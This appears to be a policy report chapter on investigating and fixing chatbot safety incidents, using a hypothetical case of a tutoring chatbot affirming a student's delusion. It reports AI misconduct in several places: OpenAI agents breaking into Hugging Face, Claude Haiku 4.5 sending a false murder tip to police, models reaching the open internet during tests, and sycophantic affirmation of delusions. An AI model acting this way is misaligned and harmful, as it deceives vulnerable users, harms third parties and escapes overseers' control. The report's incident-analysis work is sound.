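*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors, such as training data or a system prompt, are present whenever anyone uses the product. Contextual factors, such as the information available to the model, are specific to the incident. Cognitive errors are failures in how the model understands its situation or decides what to do. Investigators need different records to test each explanation, so Ezell and colleagues want companies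 to keep activity logs and system documentation, and to give investigators access to the system.

They wrote mainly about agents, but an investigator of Hanna's case would need much the same evidence:

| Evidence | What it might show | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation logs, with times | When the chatbot first endorsed her theory, and how late at night she was writing | Tutoring company, perhaps the developer |
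| Model version and settings | Whether the replies changed after an update | Developer |
| Every version of the system prompt | Whether someone had told the chatbot to be more encouraging | Tutoring company |
| Memory contents | Whether notes from earlier chats treated her theory as established physics | Whichever company runs the memory feature |
| Scores from safety classifiers (software that rates messages for danger) | Whether any message came close to triggering an alarm | Whichever company runs the classifier |
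| Records of staff decisions | Who read her brother's message, and why nobody had tested long conversations | Both companies |
| A working copy of the old version | How often the failure recurs, and what prevents it | Developer |

The system prompt is easy to overlook because anyone with access can change it in seconds. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in its system prompt. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, which helps outsiders investigate those apps, but companies like Hanna's tutoring company write their own prompts.

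Rerunning the chatbot is the best way to test a suspected cause. Suppose an investigator loads the conversation up to the night Hanna decided to leave university, generates 100 new replies to her last message, and finds that 60 support her decision. When the investigator removes the memory notes and repeats the test, 20 replies support it. When the investigator restores the notes and uses a stricter system prompt, 55 do. The memory notes would then look like a more important cause than the system prompt.

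Causes can also combine, as OpenAI believes they did in the sycophantic GPT-4o update. To check every combination of three changes, an investigator would need eight versions of the chatbot (2 × 2 × 2). Making these versions is inexpensive if the changes are to prompts and memory, but very expensive if each version requires more training.

A rerun also can't show what Hanna would have done after a better reply. She might have gone to bed, or argued until the chatbot gave in.

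### What companies delete

The cockpit voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines flight kept only the most recent two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the accident. Boeing also couldn't produce a record of the panel's removal, which made it much harder to establish who had done the work.

Evidence about a chatbot can disappear when its developer retires the model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users in February 2026. Outsiders can still read what the model wrote in the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, but they can no longer test the product that wrote it.

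Storage costs don't justify losing a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. To reproduce a chatbot, however, a company also has to keep the prompts, filters, memory software and settings used with the weights, along with hardware that can run it all.

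Conversation logs are small as well. If Hanna's 5,000 messages averaged 2,000 bytes each, they would take up 10 megabytes, and a million such logs would take up 10 terabytes. The strongest argument for deleting them is privacy. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring a training run.

A copyright lawsuit has already shown that preserving evidence can conflict with protecting users' privacy. In May 2025, at the request of The New York Times and other publishers, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users. The obligation to keep saving new chats ended that September, but by then OpenAI had spent months storing the private conversations of people who had nothing to do with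 the case.

A narrower rule would apply only after a credible report of serious harm. Once Hanna's brother wrote in, the company would keep her logs, memory notes and classifier scores, plus a copy of the chatbot as it was then. An investigator would still need her permission or a legal power to read them. If a user has died, someone has to decide whether the family can give permission. The chats may also contain secrets about friends who never gave theirs. Reading the logs on the company's premises and publishing only the necessary passages would limit the loss of privacy.

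### Lawsuits as a source of facts

At present, lawsuits are outsiders' main source of information about individual deaths. Through discovery, a family can question witnesses under oath and get chat logs, internal emails and test results that no regulator has asked for.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is one of the best-documented cases. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. She alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised relationship, and that one had told him to "come home" moments before he died. Her complaint reproduced some of the messages.

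The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words because users have a right to receive speech. This legal argument didn't require the company to explain why the chatbot had replied as it did.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including claims about defects in the app's design. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true, she made no finding on whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no court will decide that question in this case.

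A similar dispute concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court is not known to have ruled on either argument. Other families are also suing. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI on 16 October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

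Litigation isn't obviously slower than a safety inquiry. Garcia's case settled 15 months after filing, which is within the usual range for an NTSB investigation, though it could have taken much longer had it gone to trial. But the case ended in a private agreement rather than the explanation an NTSB investigation produces.

Lawsuits also have a narrower scope than independent investigations. A jury decides whether a particular company is liable for a particular death, and neither side has much reason to ask whether a rival's chatbot has the same flaw or whether a regulator missed a warning. An investigator could compare 30 similar cases and find that most began after the same update.

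Lawsuits and independent investigations are harder to compare on how much they make public. A legal complaint is usually public within days, long before an investigator would publish anything. But it contains only the messages the plaintiff chose, and the fuller evidence is often sealed, as the complete transcripts were in the Raine case. The NTSB publishes less at first but eventually releases its factual reports, whether or not the manufacturer approves.

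Families would still need the courts even with a safety board, because investigators don't award compensation and may decline a case. But someone like Hanna, who survived and might not want a judge reading her chats, could find suing worse than not knowing what happened.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The incident involved agents, not a public chatbot, but the terms of the review are useful because few outsiders have investigated a failure inside an AI company.

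METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms in detail. The two sides reached an agreement on 29 July. It covered seven questions, including one that OpenAI added, and a period of less than three weeks that OpenAI chose. Three researchers were due to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, so they spent six days there. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

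With the help of AI, the investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for what they wanted. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received the wider set on the last visit and revised the report substantially as a result. Investigators who can't request more evidence may never learn that the first batch was incomplete.

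The researchers could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented tests that could have isolated a cause. The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to review the transcripts. That model had played a small part in the incident, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

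The investigators published their 91-page report on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement and on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, which they had not seen. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

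*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers why the safeguards failed and says that external advisers, including CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings, but OpenAI hired those advisers itself.

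This was a real inquiry, and much faster than a government agency's would have been. But the NTSB would never let Boeing limit an investigation to how the panel came off, without examining how the factory worked. If Hanna's tutoring company had set similar limits, an outside investigator might have described the six weeks of flattery accurately but not been allowed to ask who had ignored her brother.

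### The three clocks in Philadelphia

An investigation can't start until someone knows there is something to investigate. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted its false tip, about an unsolved murder, through a police website at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and its instructions did not rule out filling in forms. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates that followed:

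| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The model sends the tip | 18 July | – |
| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October | 9 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports this as criticism of the company for taking two months to report the incident, but Anthropic didn't know about the incident for most of that time. The nine days between discovery and notification are also open to criticism, since a phone call takes minutes, but they were only a ninth of the delay.

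A reporting deadline that starts on discovery applies only to the nine days after it. If the state laws had covered this incident, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day limit but missed New York's 72 hours, and neither law would have shortened the 72 days before discovery. The police couldn't have triggered the deadline, because their system had marked the tip as spam and homicide investigators never saw it.

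Companies can detect failures sooner by searching their records, if they have kept them. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A similar search could look for chatbots that affirm delusions, although those conversations, unlike test transcripts, are private.

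In Hanna's case, the chatbot first endorsed her theory in week three, and her brother noticed something was wrong a few weeks later. If the support agent misfiled his message, the tutoring company might date its discovery from when someone understood the message rather than when it arrived. An investigator should record both dates, because a company that received a warning in March and recognised it in May has a different problem from one that received no warning.

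### Proposals for mandatory inquiries

METR wants outsiders to have a larger role than it had at OpenAI. Just before the agreement, it proposed independent investigations of misbehaving agents, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes. Investigators would examine, among other things, whether an incident was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's terms covered neither question. Kara's brief for GovAI also calls for independent investigations, and Ezell and colleagues want both developers and operators to keep evidence for such investigations.

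The United States has already tried a voluntary investigation board for cyberattacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and industry experts, began work in 2022. It published a highly critical report on a breach at Microsoft in 2024, but it had no power to compel evidence. The government dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were still investigating Chinese attacks on phone companies. A chatbot board would need its powers and funding written into law to avoid the same outcome.

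Cost is a fair objection to investigating every case. The NTSB's web pages list its aviation caseload as either 1,200 or 2,000 accidents and incidents a year, and most of those get a fairly short investigation. OpenAI estimates that more than a million users are in distress each week. A chatbot board could investigate perhaps 20 cases a year, choosing those that involve a new kind of failure, a cluster of cases after one update, or a warning that a company or regulator missed. Hospitals similarly reserve root cause analysis for their most serious events.

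Companies will also object that an investigator could expose trade secrets. METR's inquiry suggests that this risk is manageable, because OpenAI let outsiders read an unreleased model's reasoning on its premises and still controlled what they published. A public board should hear the company's reasons for redactions but make the final decision, so that the company can't withhold an embarrassing email by calling it a trade secret.

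Self-incrimination is a harder problem for employees than for their employers. The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to give evidence that might incriminate them, but a company can't use it to withhold documents. For a board to compel an engineer to answer questions, the law would have to bar prosecutors from using the answers. Protection like England's would go further and keep those answers from employers and plaintiffs too. Families may see this secrecy as a cover-up unless they can still get the logs and emails that existed before the inquiry began.

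A rule requiring companies to preserve evidence could come first, because it doesn't need a new agency. After a credible warning, the operator would have to keep that user's records, and the developer would have to save the version of the model the user talked to. Neither could delete this material until a regulator or court agreed. Keeping one user's records would be a small burden even for small operators, who could reasonably object to archiving everything. Companies might be slow to call a warning credible, so the duty should begin when a message describing serious harm arrives, even if no one has read it properly.

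## Turning findings into fixes and shared lessons

Once a company confirms that its chatbot has affirmed a student's delusion, the company can often make the worst replies less common within hours. A lasting fix may take months, and a later version of the model can undo it. Other companies' chatbots may have the same flaw, and those companies may never hear about the case.

### Choosing a remedy

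| Remedy | Who can apply it | Speed | How well it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Operator or developer | Minutes to hours | Poorly, because the model may stop following it in a long chat and the next edit may remove it |
| Add a filter that blocks bad replies | Operator or developer | Days to weeks | As long as someone maintains it, but only for failures it can recognise |
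| Send risky conversations to a safer model | Usually the developer | Weeks | As long as the other model really is safer |
| Return to an earlier version | Usually the developer | About a day | Temporarily, and the earlier version's flaws return |
| Retrain the model | Developer | Weeks to months | Best, though later training can undo it |
| Withdraw a feature | Whoever runs it | Hours to weeks | Until the feature comes back |

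OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in April 2025, first using a new system prompt and then rolling the update back. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, from September 2025, describes another remedy. The company planned to switch users in acute distress, during a conversation, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

Sending such conversations to a reasoning model probably made sense when the default model handled them badly, but the default model soon improved. In the mental-health test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5.2, the reasoning model GPT-5.1 Thinking gave acceptable answers in 68.4% of cases, compared with 88.3% for the default GPT-5.1 Instant. Sending someone with delusions to that reasoning model might have made the replies worse. GPT-5.2 Thinking then scored 91.5%. A company that switches models in this way has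 to check at every release that the other model is still safer.

In Hanna's case, the tutoring company's product manager could change the system prompt and cap the length of chats that afternoon. A named engineer at the developer would be responsible for retraining the model, with a deadline of perhaps 90 days. Both companies should keep the case open until the retrained model passes its tests. Otherwise, the prompt change may reduce complaints enough that they forget about the retraining.

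### Testing whether the fix worked

The developer should add the failure to the tests that every later version must pass. OpenAI already does something similar. Its prepared tests are typically very long conversations in which an older model has replied badly and the new model has to recover.

According to *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI also tests factual accuracy on anonymised conversations that users had flagged as wrong. With users' permission, a company could build a similar test from conversations that relatives or doctors had reported. It should keep some versions of each conversation out of training, because a model can learn the right answers to conversations it has seen and still fail on new ones.

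Suppose the retrained model gets through 300 test conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

After 300 trials without a failure, a million similar conversations could still contain about 10,000 failures. The real number may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 trials can't show that. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives approximately this upper bound on the failure rate, so a company that wanted to rule out more than 100 failures per million conversations would need about 30,000 clean trials.

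The trials also have to be independent. If the developer runs 30 scripts ten times each, and each script either always passes or always fails, it has effectively run only 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 9.5%.

Showing that a partial fix has worked takes many test conversations. A tester needs about 750 before the fix and another 750 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 6% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level.

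Even a large test covers only the situations its designers thought of, so the company also has to monitor the live product. The detector it uses for this may miss delusions about physics, and the live failure rate would then look low both before and after the fix. New complaints from users and their relatives are a useful second check.

### Checking for side effects

A chatbot could pass every self-harm test by refusing to discuss suicide at all, but it would then fail a nurse asking about overdoses or someone whose friend has just died. Testers can check for this by pairing each dangerous script with a similar harmless one and reporting the failure rates for both. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Companies should publish those two results together, because either can improve at the expense of the other.

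OpenAI also checked for side effects when it introduced the notes that carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation to another. It says the wider update that included the notes improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It reports a 39% improvement across separate conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

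In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. This is a weak test of side effects, because users' preferences had misled OpenAI in April 2025, and because the notes are most likely to do damage in other kinds of chats. A better test would involve someone who joked about dying last week and now needs to know the correct dose of a parent's medicine. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes, and a mistaken note could make ChatGPT answer too cautiously when a person needs a plain answer.

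### Whether fixes last

OpenAI's scores after its October 2025 update show how much a fix can change from one version to the next:

| Default ChatGPT model | Acceptable replies, mental health | Acceptable replies, emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 27.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | 99.5% | 93.8% |

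Most of the improvement lasted. The mental-health score fell and then recovered, while the score for emotional reliance fell slightly in both later versions.

OpenAI's models regressed more clearly in conversations about self-harm. OpenAI introduced tests with simulated users before the launch of GPT-5.3 Instant. In June 2026, an update to GPT-5.5 Instant raised the share of acceptable messages in the self-harm version of these tests from 85.2% to 96.7%. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1%, so the share of unacceptable messages tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI calls the decline statistically significant but released the model because an online experiment had shown no increase in bad replies.

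The online result may be accurate, since the simulated users are unusually difficult. But this is the second time, after GPT-5.3 Instant, that OpenAI has released a model with a worse self-harm score and promised to investigate why its tests gave different results. Publishing the findings of those investigations would be more reassuring.

Outsiders also have trouble following one score over time. OpenAI's May 2026 system card gives GPT-5.3 Instant 88.4% on prepared self-harm conversations, while the August card gives the same model 84.6%. OpenAI explains that its tests and graders change and that it scores the latest version of each older model. Three former federal officials, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), object that occasional results on measures the company picked can't show whether harm is declining. A company could respond by running one unchanged set of tests on every model, alongside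 its newer tests.

### How other industries follow up

Makers of medical devices have to follow a process called corrective and preventive action. Corrective action removes the cause of a problem that has occurred, and preventive action removes the cause of one that might occur. US rules require the manufacturer to investigate the cause, check that its action works, make sure the action doesn't make the device less safe, and keep records. A chatbot developer under the same rules would have to check that a fix didn't make the chatbot less safe.

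A device recall can involve repairing the product or updating its software where it is, as well as sending it back. The FDA ranks recalls by how much harm the fault could cause, and manufacturers check that customers received the warning and acted on it. The former officials at Georgetown Law want companies to recall a chatbot if they can't stop dangerous sycophancy. Developers could do this more easily than device makers because they can change a model on their own servers for everyone at once, though they can't do so for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

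Recalls depend on a company admitting a defect. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers denied defects and gave regulators confusing answers when the rules on what to disclose were vague. One later voluntarily recalled its cars for the same problem the regulator had identified. A developer could similarly call its chatbot's flattery a matter of style until it decided to fix the problem.

Aviation regulators can act on every aircraft of the same design. The day after the Alaska Airlines accident in January 2024, the FAA grounded about 171 similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them. It did this through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that names the affected aircraft, the work required and the deadline. Alaska and United then found loose bolts on other planes.

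The nearest equivalent for AI is in the European Union, where the AI Office can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A narrower order would also be useful, such as one requiring every homework app built on a certain model to limit long chats until the developer fixes the model.

The NTSB can't order anyone to act on its safety recommendations, but it makes inaction public. When the US Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, receives a recommendation, it has 90 days to state whether it will carry out all, part or none of it, and must give a timetable or its reasons for refusing. The board then publishes its verdict on the response, such as "Closed—Unacceptable Action". GovAI wants someone to check whether AI developers carry out their plans to fix failures. A public list of verdicts like the NTSB's would be an easy way to start, because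 it requires no power to impose penalties.

### Why hospitals learned little from their reports

Hospitals have collected reports of mistakes for decades, but many patient-safety researchers think hospitals have learned too little from them. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 293 cases in which hospital care had harmed Medicare patients. Staff had reported 40 of these to their hospital's reporting system. The hospitals investigated 28 of those 40 and changed a policy or practice after five.

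Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed studies of incident reporting and found some evidence that it led hospitals to change their procedures, but little that it improved patients' outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues (2016) interviewed 11 patient-safety experts, who blamed its shortcomings on problems including poor processing of reports, a lack of visible action and too little involvement by doctors. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae argues that healthcare copied aviation's habit of collecting reports but put much less effort into investigating them.

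Defenders of reporting reasonably reply that outcomes are hard to measure, because a hospital that encourages honesty will record more incidents even as it becomes safer. Macrae himself wants hospitals to keep reporting incidents but investigate them better. In 2022, England began letting hospitals concentrate on the incidents they could learn most from, instead of investigating every one above a set level of severity. This seems sensible, although it also lets a hospital avoid investigating an embarrassing case.

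Chatbot companies and regulators could easily repeat the hospitals' mistake, because an online form costs far less than the staff to read the reports. If a form attracts 1,000 reports a week and each takes two hours to assess, that is 2,000 hours a week, or 50 full-time staff, before anyone investigates a case. The Frontier Model Forum warns that requiring companies to report incidents doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond. The Forum has an interest in keeping the rules narrow, since it represents companies that would have to file the reports, but the hospital evidence supports this warning.

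### Who should hear back

People stop reporting if nothing seems to happen. Wei and Heim note that some railroads left their industry's confidential reporting system because they considered it ineffective. Hanna's brother should get a reply from someone who has read his message, and later learn whether the company confirmed a flaw and what it changed. The company can tell him this without showing him his sister's chats.

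Companies should also tell affected users about safety failures. The former officials at Georgetown Law propose direct notices with specific examples. Their model is a 2021 case in which the FTC required the maker of Flo, a period-tracking app, to tell users that it had shared their health information with other companies. A month after the proposal, the attorneys general asked chatbot companies to send users similar notices.

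Notifying users about a chatbot's harmful reply needs more care than notifying them about data sharing. Repeating the reply to someone who is suicidal could harm them further, and an unreliable detector would trigger notices to people whose chats were harmless. A clinician should help write the notice, and if it will describe the conversation in detail, a person should check that conversation first.

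The developer also needs to warn every operator that uses the model. Hanna's tutoring company may fix its own app while a dozen other homework apps keep the same flaw.

What a company can safely tell the public depends on the failure. Wei and Heim point out that sharing security vulnerabilities can help attackers, but sharing safety hazards is critical to learning. A company could publish the failure in Hanna's case almost immediately, including an invented script, the model version, the failure rate and the retest results, but it should leave out her own messages. If a jailbreak produces self-harm instructions, the company should wait for a fix before publishing the failure and never print the instructions.

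### Sharing between developers

Six companies have a formal agreement to share safety information. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange it through the Frontier Model Forum under a voluntary agreement that members signed in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and flaws, such as jailbreaks
- threats of unauthorised access to models or tampering with them
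- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

Mental-health harm isn't on the list. A company could argue that flattering people who have delusions is a "weakness" that compromises a model's safety, but the Forum's examples involve attacks on models. The agreement lets recipients use what they learn to train models on known safety gaps, so little besides the scope would need to change. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief doesn't describe them.

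OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further at least once. In 2025 each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested from either company except OpenAI's o3. Some models came to support the beliefs of simulated users who seemed delusional. Because Anthropic's own models shared the problem, the result is hard to dismiss as an attack on a competitor. The exercise also shows that rivals don't have to disclose their training methods to test each other's products for the kind of failure Hanna met.

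Shared tests are easier to arrange than shared incident reports because they needn't contain anyone's private chats. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced an open set of realistic mental-health conversations, developed with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI says the benchmark covers a wider range of needs than earlier tests, which concentrated on emergencies. The company's October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), then included the benchmark among its tests. If rivals published their scores too, readers could compare products on the same conversations. However, a public benchmark needs to keep some questions private, as NOHARM does, or be replaced regularly.

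All of this sharing is voluntary. GovAI notes that even the European Union's reporting rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

### Measuring a reporting system

Six measures would reveal more about a reporting system than the number of reports it receives:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first harmful reply to the first time anyone notices | It leaves out failures that nobody has noticed |
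| Time to acknowledge | From a report's arrival to a reply from someone who has read it | An automatic reply takes seconds |
| Time to fix | From a report's arrival to a passed retest | A company may count a quick prompt change as the fix |
| Share of findings closed | Confirmed findings with a passed retest, divided by all confirmed findings | A company may refuse to confirm the difficult ones |
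| Recurrence | Fixed failures that return in a later version, divided by all those retested | A company that retests only easy cases will look good |
| Serious cases first learned from outside | Serious cases that outsiders noticed first, divided by all known serious cases | The share will be low if outsiders have no way to report |

Suppose Hanna's chatbot first endorsed her theory on day 15. Her brother wrote to the company on day 40, the support agent understood his message on day 49, and the company changed the prompt on day 50. The retrained model passed its tests on day 140. The company could say that it responded within a day of recognising the problem, but 100 days passed between the brother's message and the lasting fix. If the company published the dates, readers could see both intervals.

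Average times can also hide the worst cases. If a company fixes 80 of 100 findings in three days and never fixes the other 20, its median time to fix is still three days. The company should publish the number of open cases and how long they have been open.

No developer is known to publish all six measures regularly for chatbot safety failures. Recurrence is closest to being public, because readers can work out some of it from OpenAI's system cards. Google has disclosed what share of the AI reports to its bounty programme led to product changes, which isn't the same as the share of confirmed flaws it fixed. Some dates come out after individual incidents, as with Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

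It can be hard to tell who found a problem first. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. The public therefore first heard about the case from the victim, but this order doesn't prove that Hugging Face noticed the problem first.

The former officials at Georgetown Law ask companies for several of these figures, including the share of incidents resolved within 24, 48 and 72 hours and the share of complainants who heard back. Large developers may already have much of the data. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that it has formal incident plans with set escalation thresholds and staff on call. The institute found no information about a Google DeepMind framework for reporting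 serious incidents. A company with staff on call normally records when an alert arrives and when someone resolves it, so publishing response times each quarter should take little extra work.
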